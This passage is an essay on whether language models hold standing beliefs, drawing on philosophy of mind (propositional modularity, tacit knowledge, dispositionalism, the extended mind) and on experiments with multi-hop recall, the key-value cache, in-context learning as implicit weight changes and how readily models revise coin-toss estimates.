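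They tested Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first checked whether mentioning the song made the activations favour Wonder's name, then whether strengthening that effect brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Wonder directly. For certain types of question, they found signs of both steps, from song to singer and from singer to mother, in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, which was also the only one that became more reliable in larger models.

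A model can also get such a question right by a shortcut, if its training text mentioned the song and the mother together. In a second 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues removed questions that allowed this shortcut, as far as they could. When the best models knew both facts behind a remaining question, they combined them about 80 per cent of the time if the unstated item linking the facts was a country, but only about 5 per cent if it was a year.

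Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, removed the shortcut by training models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, on invented facts and then asking questions that required two of them. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Otherwise, they did no better than chance if the two facts had come from separate training documents, although they could combine facts that had appeared in the same document or in the prompt. A 2025 revision of the paper qualifies the claim in the title, because models sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary training. The failure may therefore depend largely on how models store facts from brief extra training.

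The later work on Dallas and Austin shows that some models combine stored facts within a single forward pass, though Gemma-3-4B-it often failed to.

These results complicate the idea that a model tacitly believes whatever follows easily from its stored facts. Inferring that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin has the same logical form as answering a question that requires first recalling someone's year of birth, and a person who knew the separate facts would find both easy. A model may make the first inference in a single pass but need to write out the steps for the second. If tacit belief is limited to what a model can derive in one pass, the model would tacitly believe the first conclusion and only be disposed to believe the second. Ease of inference has to be measured for each model and each kind of fact, and human intuition about obvious consequences is a poor guide.

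A language model's failure to combine two facts it can state separately is not evidence that it doesn't believe each of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two accounts of how people store beliefs. On one, all of a person's beliefs form a single connected web. On the other, they sit in separate fragments, so a person can update one belief without updating others logically related to it, and may even have several copies of the same belief. The facts a model cannot combine look a lot like beliefs in different fragments.

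### Separate beliefs in shared weights

Talk of fragments still assumes that the fragments contain separate beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), the philosophers William Ramsey and Stephen Stich, with Joseph Garon, argued that a certain kind of neural network contains no separate beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues begin with how people ordinarily talk about belief. We assume that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, a man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that beliefs can act as separate causes. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that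 the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did. Ramsey and colleagues call this view, that beliefs are discrete, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and actions, propositional modularity.

Older computer models of memory fit the package easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so one can delete a single node or check which nodes were active during an inference. But a network may instead spread everything it has learned over the same weights. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the rest of the argument. No identifiable part of such a network represents a single proposition, so the representation of a particular proposition cannot cause anything in the network's computation. Ordinary psychology requires particular beliefs to be causes. If such networks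 are the best models of human thought, then ordinary psychology is false, and beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim and took no position on whether the mind is such a network. The condition is easier to defend for a language model, which is a neural network by construction, though whether it is the right kind remains open. The conclusion would also be narrower, because the argument, if it works, would show that the model has no beliefs without casting doubt on human beliefs.

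Egan's main reply is that the second step does not follow from the first. A representation can be spread over many weights and still do something in particular. A network with only two weights shows how. Let its output be

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and suppose that it should output 4 for the input $(1,1)$ and 2 for the input $(1,-1)$. The weights $(3,1)$ do this, since $3+1=4$ and $3-1=2$. Neither weight belongs to either answer. Now change the weights to $(2,2)$. The output for $(1,1)$ is still 4, but the output for $(1,-1)$ has gone from 2 to 0. The network has "forgotten" one answer and kept the other, although both answers used both weights and both weights changed.

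The example also shows that Ramsey and colleagues are partly right. The change also moved the output for the input $(1,0)$ from 3 to 2, so a third answer changed. Two weights allow only two answers to vary independently. A network that stores more facts than it has independent directions will have trouble changing one fact without disturbing others.

Perhaps it should not worry us much that a network cannot lose beliefs strictly one at a time, because people cannot either. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. She compares beliefs to genes. The gene for sickle cell anaemia causes the disease and is a distinct unit in genetics, but its chemical structure is probably not a distinct unit in biochemistry. Similarly, beliefs can be separate causes in ordinary psychology without corresponding to separate parts of a network.

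The two routes to "Austin" that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a counterpart to Clouseau's case. The researchers could test whether the route through Texas contributed to the answer, though Ramsey and colleagues thought that questions of this kind might have no answer in such networks. But the routes were found in activations, whereas a dense model uses the same weights in every pass, whichever fact contributes to the answer.

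Egan also offers an early version of the comparison, suggesting that standing beliefs may be explainable by a network's connection strengths and learning history, and occurrent beliefs by its current pattern of activation. Some thirty years later, Chalmers proposed nearly the same placement for language models, as did Goldstein and Levinstein. Egan's wording is more careful than Chalmers's, since connection strengths can explain why a system has a standing belief without encoding the belief, much as the shape of a river bed explains where the water will go.

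### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, tries to describe what the weights hold without claiming that they hold beliefs. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. (This differs from tacit belief, which concerns consequences a person has never considered.) A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A system whose answers merely fit that sentence conforms to it, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge lies between these, in a system that doesn't contain the sentence in readable form but has some internal structure that causes all the answers that fit it.

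Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains with prompts about landmarks. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do. Second, all inputs that concern the same fact must lead to their outputs through a common cause inside the system, a condition Davies calls causal systematicity. Third, those inputs must share some property that triggers that common cause.

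Causal systematicity rules out a network that has memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately. We can test for this by intervening on the network. If its answers about the tower have a common cause, changing that cause should change all of them, whereas changing one memorised sentence should change only that one. The same test distinguishes a network with an entry for *p-or-q* from one that derives it, so Davies's account keeps the distinction that Chalmers's definition loses.

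Davies thought that networks would fail the condition about a shared property. In the networks of the time, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" could differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two would not necessarily engage the same cause. Budding relaxes the condition, arguing that in a language model it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to get similar vectors. She argues that the embedding layer, which turns tokens into their starting vectors, ensures this.

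She concedes more than she needs to in one respect. Apart from any position information, a transformer's starting vector for the token "coffee" is the same in both phrases, so single words meet Davies's original condition. The condition is harder to meet for whole sentences. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair" share few tokens, and the embedding layer cannot link them to the same thing. If the model treats them alike, later layers must have connected them.

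Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from the editing experiments of Meng and colleagues. When they changed where a model located a landmark, its answers to paraphrased prompts usually changed too, and its answers about other things mostly did not. Budding calls this evidence preliminary and points out that neither result was perfect. She also discusses Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can work well in layers where causal tracing did not locate the fact.

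That finding weakens the argument more than she admits. If an edit can override a fact from many layers, its success shows that the paraphrases all pass through the edited place, but not that the original fact was stored there or had a single cause anywhere. The editing method also ties the change to the subject's name, so paraphrases that keep the name are an easy test. The experiments on Dallas and Texas offer better evidence of a common cause, because the researchers altered something the model was already using.

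Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to belief, but reports a reason for doubt. Speakers use their tacit knowledge of grammar to form sentences and for little else, whereas a belief can be used for many purposes. Someone who believes there is a rail strike can use that belief to plan a trip, excuse a late colleague or win an argument. Finding a common cause for a model's answers to several paraphrases of one question falls far short of showing that the model can use the information so widely.

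### A stored content or a pattern of dispositions

How much range matters depends on what a belief is. Representationalists think a belief is a stored content, like Harry's representation of plaid ties as hideous. On their view, whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital depends on whether its weights contain the right sort of stored item.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds instead that to believe something is to fit a certain pattern of dispositions well enough. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants one, to offer a thirsty guest a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and she may have a good excuse for not showing one of them, such as being too stingy to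 share.

On this account, the weights help explain why the model has its dispositions, but they are not themselves beliefs. Looking among them for the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a mistake about what kind of thing a belief is. A file of weights on a disk can't answer questions by itself, so the dispositions belong to the whole system, which includes the weights, the software that runs them and whatever text is in the context.

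Schwitzgebel designed the account for people who only partly fit the pattern. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described what she would say and do in various situations, there is nothing left to discover about whether she believes the rule, and no place in her head where we could look for the belief. He mentions a common case of this sort, in which people recognise a correct answer when they hear it but cannot come up with it themselves. A model that agrees with a fact in a yes-or-no question but fails to produce it in an open one is in the same position. The question of what such a model really believes may have no answer.

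In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists face a dilemma. If any system with the right dispositions counts as storing the content of a belief, then representationalism is just dispositionalism in misleading language. If storing the content requires a particular design, then representationalists are relying on a guess about how the mind works, and the simpler their picture of it, the more likely it is to be wrong.

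We can partly test the representationalist view in language models. The experiments on recall and editing fit badly with a simple version of it, in which each fact is a single item that stays idle until something retrieves it. But representationalists need not hold that version. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects Schwitzgebel's account and stresses that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. Storage across several layers could be another format, provided researchers can still manipulate a fact separately from others. The Texas experiments make this plausible for some facts but do not establish it for everything a model can say.

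A dispositionalist can still use Audi's distinction. Someone who remembers a product and someone who can work it out are both disposed to give it when asked, but they may behave differently when nobody asks. Suppose an invoice lists 37 chairs at 48 dollars each, for a total of 1,676 dollars. Someone who already believes that 37 × 48 is 1,776 may notice the mistake at a glance, while someone who can only work it out will notice it if she decides to check. Similarly, if a language model picks up on the error while summarising the invoice for some other purpose, that is better evidence of standing belief than a correct answer to a direct question, although a model that multiplies every pair of numbers in its input would also catch the error.

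Schwitzgebel's account raises a difficulty for language models that representationalism avoids. He gives a central role to dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at the empty fridge, and it is highly controversial whether any model has experiences. A model without them could fit only part of the pattern of dispositions. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has since proposed a modified notion, "belief*", which avoids the question of consciousness. Chalmers himself avoids it by allowing "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, but these require so little that he counts a thermostat as having them.

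### Stated beliefs and actions

If belief is a pattern of dispositions, the natural test for it is whether a model's statements about a question predict its decisions. Smolin and Wilder's experiments on kidney disease, Werewolf and social science are the most direct test so far. For each case, they used three prompts to elicit a probability, each in a different format, and 13 to elicit a decision. They then used the probabilities to predict the decisions and vice versa, in both directions through the single inferred degree of belief $z$.

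Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets that should make no difference to someone who cares only about the expected result. Take a bet that pays $r$ points if the patient has kidney disease and costs one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet is worth taking when

$$pr>(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{1}{r+1}$$

When $r=2$, the threshold is one third. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in two other ways, by telling the model to act whenever the probability exceeded one third, and by telling it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. They used four values of $r$, with thresholds from 33.3 down to 5 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 25 per cent should refuse at the highest threshold and act at the other three, however the question is worded.

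The strongest models came close to this. Of three models compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed nearest to the instructed thresholds, Qwen3 32B strayed further and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. Their decisions still tended to follow $z$, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities that they can simply read off and apply.

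For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90 per cent as well as an estimate of the hidden number $z$ from all the remaining responses did, measured by how far each beat chance. These models' stated confidence is therefore a good guide to their choices, at least in this kind of problem. For the most capable models, the formula fitted to two domains and two ways of wording the choice also predicted decisions in the third domain under the third wording. It ranked nearly all of these decisions correctly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, which makes it hard to dismiss $z$ as merely a summary of one set of answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

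A dispositionalist can take this as good evidence that strong models have beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they have standing beliefs. The model formed its view about a particular patient's kidneys after reading about the patient in the prompt, and it almost certainly had no such view before. In Audi's terms, the experiment shows that the model has a disposition to form beliefs, and that the beliefs it forms are consistent with one another. A similar test for standing belief would have to use questions the model can answer from training alone, and compare its answers with what it does when those answers matter to some other task.

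The branching experiment, run on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 with 30 cases in each domain, separates part of what the weights contribute from what a model adds while it reasons. About half of the variation in answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict responses that followed another, as expected if both drew on the same weights and the same case. But responses that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better, sometimes by a wide margin. Beyond the weights and the case, these responses shared only text in the context.

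## The context window as a temporary store

In a standard transformer, a token can directly affect the computation at a later token only through attention. Reasoning in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment could influence the answers that followed it only in this way, as can anything a user said an hour ago. The keys and values that attention reads stay in the key-value cache between passes. In some respects, this cache fits the philosophers' picture of standing belief better than the weights do.

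### Matching a query to the cache

When a model processes a new token, each attention head multiplies that token's query by the key of every token so far and divides by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Softmax then turns these scores into shares of attention by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The method comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attention as a content-addressable memory, which retrieves entries by how well they match a request.

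Our example is the user who said that Australia's capital had moved to Melbourne and then asked for help with a spreadsheet. We assume the cache holds only three tokens and keys have length 4, so $\sqrt d=2$.

| Cached token | Key | Share for the query (3, 0, 0, 0) | Share for the query (0, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 99.5% | 0.25% |
| "column" | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 0.25% | 99.5% |
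| "thanks" | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A head might compute the query (3, 0, 0, 0) when the user asks where the government sits. The query's dot product with the key for "Melbourne" is 12, which becomes 6 after division by 2, and $e^6$ is about 403. The other two products are 0, and $e^0=1$. "Melbourne" therefore gets 403/405 of the attention, and the head's output is almost exactly the value stored for "Melbourne". While the model works on the spreadsheet, the query might be (0, 3, 0, 0), and "Melbourne" gets 1/405 of the attention, although its key and value are unchanged.

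An entry in the cache is close to the usual picture of a standing belief as a stored item that a cue can retrieve, a picture the weights fit badly. Each entry has a specific location, so an engineer can find the key and value for "Melbourne" in a given layer and delete them.

Deleting the keys and values for "Melbourne" might not delete the news, though. The model computed the vectors of later tokens, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence, partly from "Melbourne", so their keys and values may contain some of the same information.

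Inactivity is also a matter of degree here, since softmax never gives a share of exactly zero. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so it computes 1,024 sets of shares for every new token. "Melbourne" is inactive only if its share is negligible in every head that affects the output. Some newer methods save time by separating active from inactive tokens more sharply. *HHR* (2026), for instance, sets its selection so that only about 1.5 per cent of the cached tokens are finally chosen, and the others are inactive for that step.

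### The size of the cache

Each token leaves one key and one value in every layer for every key-value head. In a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and keys and values of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, one token takes

$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=128\ \text{KiB}$$

A context of 131,072 tokens then takes $131{,}072\times 131{,}072=2^{34}$ bytes, or 16 GiB.

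These are the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and vectors of length 4,096 divided among 32 attention heads, or 128 numbers per head. But the original Llama 3 accepted only 8,192 tokens, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025), and a cache for that many takes 1 GiB. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, has the longer context. *RefineKV* (2026) gives the same dimensions for that model, and *HHR* gives a limit of 131,072 tokens.

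The model's 8.03 billion weights take up 16.06 billion bytes at the same precision. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the cache reaches this size at about 122,500 tokens. A full context therefore needs slightly more memory than the weights, which hold what the model learned in training.

The size of the cache does not show that the model knows as much about the conversation as it does about the world. Llama 2 7B, an older model of similar size, uses four times as much space per token because its attention heads do not share keys and values. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) puts its cache at about 64 GB for a context of this length, but we would not expect it to remember four times as much.

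Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them, and the text of a full context fits into roughly 280 kilobytes. The key-value cache for that text is about 60,000 times larger. All of the extra data comes from running the text through the weights, which can, for example, give the word "it" a vector that reflects what "it" refers to. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the key-value cache to the small, fast cache beside a computer's processor. The comparison fits because the model can rebuild the key-value cache from the text.

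### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a written note can be part of what someone believes. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers (who also places a model's dispositional attitudes in its weights) describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes whatever he needs to know, and goes there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

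Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person could look up as a belief. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is constantly available and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can also access the information easily, automatically endorses what he finds, and wrote it down because he had consciously endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

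Text in the context is more constantly available than Otto's notebook. Otto could leave his notebook behind, but a model with full attention must compare its queries with every key in the cache to produce each token. The text stays available only until the conversation ends or the software removes it.

Ready access is less certain. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that models cannot always use what is visible in a long context, because attention becomes diluted and they make less use of material in the middle. In the toy example, if the cache held 10,000 other tokens, each with a score of 0, dilution would reduce the share for "Melbourne" from 99.5 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, although its key would match the query as well as before. A head could restore the original share by learning to produce a score of about 14.5 for "Melbourne" instead of 6.

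Sometimes a model can use information in the context for one purpose but not for another. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, models read a record of coin tosses and then either continued the record or estimated how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. With a record of 64 tosses, the continuations of Llama 3.1 8B followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully, but its estimates had a slope of only 0.02. The estimates of Qwen3-8B had a slope of 0.20, which rose to 0.96 once the model had counted the heads in writing. The record already contained the information Qwen3-8B needed. In Audi's terms, the record gave the model a disposition to believe something about the next hundred tosses, and the model formed the belief by counting.

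Most text in the context does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto writes down only what he takes to be true, but a user may paste in a novel or a fraudulent email, and a model that endorsed everything in its context would be useless for checking either. Models differ even in how they treat plain statements of fact. The same coin experiments included a sentence reporting a source's claim about the probability of heads. When asked to predict the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the reported rate whatever sixteen new tosses showed, while five other models revised it. One of the five, Qwen3-32B, also took into account how often the source had been right. After the new tosses, it kept 83 per cent of its reliance on a source with a good record, but 45 per cent for a source with a poor one. Its behaviour is closer to how a person treats a stranger's report than to how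 Otto treats his notebook.

A user's text cannot meet the condition of past endorsement, because the model had no part in writing it. The model's own output is a better candidate, since a model, if it can endorse anything, presumably endorses a conclusion it has just worked out and written down. But a model also writes fiction and arguments it later rejects, and a developer can insert words into the model's part of the conversation that it never wrote. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, then, only a few claims in a context may qualify as beliefs while they remain there, mainly those the model has reached itself and goes on using.

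Many philosophers reject the argument even for Otto. Clark and Chalmers discuss one objection, that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself by reading. They reply that this adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by a belief about what is in her memory. The objection seems right about a language model with a search tool, which has to run a search before the contents of a web page can affect its answer. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers don't agree on whether retrieved documents count as "external" or "contextual" memory. Once the page is in the context, the model doesn't need a further belief about where to look, because its attention heads compare queries with keys whether or not it has one.

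Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), object that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. The text in a context also consists of conventional marks. But no convention assigns a meaning to the keys and values that a model computes from the text and caches, and researchers need probes and interventions to find out what information they carry. If Adams and Aizawa are right, researchers looking for a belief in the context should look in the cache rather than the text, though they would still need to show that the cached vectors mean something in their own right.

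The strongest objection to treating the cache as a store of beliefs comes from Daniel Weiskopf's *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2008). He argues that when a person learns something new, related beliefs normally change along with it, whereas notes in a notebook stay the same until someone corrects them. The cache has the same defect as the notebook. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so later information never changes the keys and values already stored. Suppose the user says at the end of the hour that the announcement about Melbourne was a joke. The entries for the announcement stay the same, as do any that the model computed from them in the meantime. The model only adds new entries, and every later answer about the capital depends on how attention combines them with the old ones. People don't always update all their related beliefs either, but they can revise an old belief,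 whereas a model can't revise an old entry in an ordinary cache.

### A context as a change of weights

Whether stored text counts as belief may depend more on its effect than on its location. If adding text to a context had the same effect as changing the weights, one might say the model had briefly acquired a new standing belief. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a precise sense, it does have the same effect.

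They consider a single transformer block, which consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that network. For the token the model is processing (the query token), let $a$ be the output of attention without the context, and let $a+d$ be the output with it. Instead of supplying the context, one could change $W$ by

$$\Delta W=\frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{|a|^2}$$

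Since $a^\top a=|a|^2$, multiplying the new matrix by $a$ gives

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+Wd=W(a+d)$$

The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers either way. $\Delta W$ is the smallest change that has this effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, with $a=(1,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$. Then

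$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This equals $a+d$, as it should. In full transformers, which add each block's input back to its output, the equivalence also requires a change to a constant term. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a 10-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token position and to a more realistic block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for the design of Google's Gemma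 models.

The theorem is easy to overinterpret because it assumes very little about the model. For any non-zero $a$, some rank-one change to the weights will produce any desired output. Dherin and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. They also stress that the computer never carries out the change. The theorem only describes a different computation that would have given the same result.

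They do have some evidence that the imagined changes resemble learning. In their small transformer, the changes pointed in much the same direction as those from ordinary training on the same examples, and they reduced the error in a similar way. This result is more informative than the theorem, because the algebra doesn't guarantee it for a trained model. But the examples were numerical, and reading a news story is a quite different task.

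The larger problem for an account of belief is that $\Delta W$ depends on the query. Suppose that, for a second question, $a=(0,1)$ and $d=(1,0)$. The required change is now

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A single matrix with a 1 in each of the two places can still handle both questions. But no matrix that is right for both can also be right for a third question to which the context is irrelevant, with $a=(1,1)$ and $d=(0,0)$. The third question requires no change to the model, whereas the combined matrix would add $(1,1)$ to the result.

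A standing belief is supposed to be one lasting state behind many answers. In general, no single change to $W$ serves as such a state for a context. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, also makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix, but it makes the change once and stores it, so every later prompt runs through the altered weights.

A single change may still come close to reproducing the effect of the context. Dherin and colleagues computed a fixed "thought patch" by finding the matrix that best fitted the separate changes for a set of sample queries. In a one-layer transformer, a patch based on up to 100 queries gave nearly the same results as the full context on 100 new ones. The model's task was again to fit simple numerical relationships, where one rule covers every query, unlike in a conversation that mentions Melbourne, a spreadsheet and a birthday party.

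The idea of temporary weights is much older than the transformer. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave every connection in a network two weights. The slow weight held long-term knowledge, and the fast weight held temporary knowledge and decayed towards zero. In *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that learns to set the fast weights of another network.

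Attention becomes very similar to this if one leaves out the softmax. Dherin and colleagues work through this case, known as linear attention. The contribution of a stretch of context $Y$ to the attention output is then

$$d=\Big(\sum_{y\in Y}v_y k_y^\top\Big)\,q$$

The sum in brackets is a matrix that does not depend on the query $q$, so the model can build it up token by token and then discard the individual keys and values. In this case every answer does draw on a single stored state, although the change to $W$ would still differ from one query to the next. Because all the tokens share a matrix of fixed size, they can interfere with one another.

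Some current models combine the two kinds of attention. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, three of every four layers use a form of linear attention that carries a state forward, and the fourth uses ordinary attention with a growing cache. Such a model has both something much like fast weights and a cache of separate entries, so neither description alone fits its temporary store.

### Equal answers and readiness to revise

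Two people may give the same answer but differ in how readily they would change it. Suppose both think a coin has an even chance of landing heads. One has seen a single head in two tosses, the other 20 heads in 40. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about the coin and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses gives the next head a probability of

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Both people start with an estimate of 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the first person's estimate should rise to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second's only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Their standing beliefs differ, but this can't be seen from their initial answers.

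*Same Answer, Different Future* measures this difference in language models. It calls the number of new observations that a belief is worth its "weight"; "firmness" avoids confusion with a model's weights. The researchers vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in $m$ new tosses, then find how strongly the model's later estimate depends on each. If the two slopes are $a$ and $S$ (this $a$ has nothing to do with the attention output above), the firmness is

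$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has slopes of 64/82 and 16/82. The ratio of the slopes is 4, so the firmness is $16\times 4=64$, the number of tosses on which the original belief was based.

In the most direct test, models read either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as the same evidence. The researchers chose cases where a model's estimates from the record and the summary differed by less than 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models that they ran themselves, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. Only Qwen3-32B revised both by the same amount.

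So contexts that lead to the same answer can differ in how readily the model revises it, even when the evidence is equal, and a single answer doesn't show this difference. Across all nine open-weight models, 64 tosses had the effect of between 20 and 53 observations when given as a record, and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

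To explain the difference, *Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that the models keep no count of their evidence and estimate the amount afresh each time from the tokens they attend to. Another possibility is that a model forms a view of the coin as it reads and also stores how firmly it holds that view.

To test whether the model stored firmness, the researchers copied activations from the last few tokens of a 64-toss record into the same positions of an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth about 2 observations after the copying, compared with 21 for the long one. Adding the average difference between long and short records as a vector didn't increase that number. If the model had stored firmness at the end of the record, at least one of these interventions should have transferred some of it.

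In another test, the researchers hid part of the cache in Llama 3.1 8B by preventing every token after a 64-toss record from attending to its first 48 tosses. The model had already computed the vectors for the last 16 tosses with all the earlier ones available, so these vectors could have held a running summary. But the influence of the record on the model's continuations dropped to 34 per cent of its former level, and the firmness dropped to 29 per cent, from 14.4 observations to 4.2. A separate record of 16 tosses gave a firmness of 6.6 observations. For this task, at least, the cache entries for the last 16 tosses held little of the earlier evidence. The researchers acknowledge that hiding tokens lowers the influence and the firmness together, so this test cannot rule out a separate store of firmness.

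The proposal also explains why new evidence so easily undid steering in the two 8-billion-weight models. Steering changed how these models continued the record but had little effect on their estimates. It altered the activations at the end of the record, but the text still described the original tosses, so nothing in the text supported the steered continuation when new tosses arrived. After sixteen tosses, the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B kept about 40 per cent of a steered change, compared with 29 per cent of a difference that came from a real record. Its linear-attention layers may have preserved the change in their running state, much as fast weights would. But it was the only hybrid model in the steering tests, so the cause could be some other difference between it and the two older models.

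If the re-reading account is right, a model's answer and its readiness to revise that answer both depend on the text, the weights and the question. The question has a large effect. When researchers asked Qwen3-32B for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, a summary of 64 tosses was worth 128 observations and a record was worth 24. When they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, the summary was worth 42 and the record 53. These results do not fit the idea of a stored belief with a fixed strength, but Schwitzgebel could describe them as an uneven pattern of dispositions.

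Writing the evidence down made the models much more consistent. When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and a larger Qwen model reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 observations, whether the tosses came as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as worth about 64, although the researchers could not switch off a reasoning step in Claude. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the firmness of a record. The models that wrote out their counts used them even when they had miscounted, as Otto would follow a wrong address in his notebook.

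## How far the context window behaves like working memory

How well Karpathy's comparison of the context window to working memory fits depends on what working memory is, and psychologists have two leading theories. In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that people have separate temporary stores for different kinds of material. A phonological loop holds words and sounds, such as a phone number someone repeats under their breath, and a visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. A central executive directs attention and controls both. In 2000, Baddeley added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, which *Working Memory From the Psychological and Neurosciences Perspectives* describes as a temporary store that integrates information from different senses.

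*Experiential traces first* explains Nelson Cowan's theory that attention selects the relevant part of long-term memory, and that whatever is in the focus of attention is thereby in working memory. The focus holds about four items, or "chunks", each of which can be a complex idea. The theory has no separate stores for words and images.

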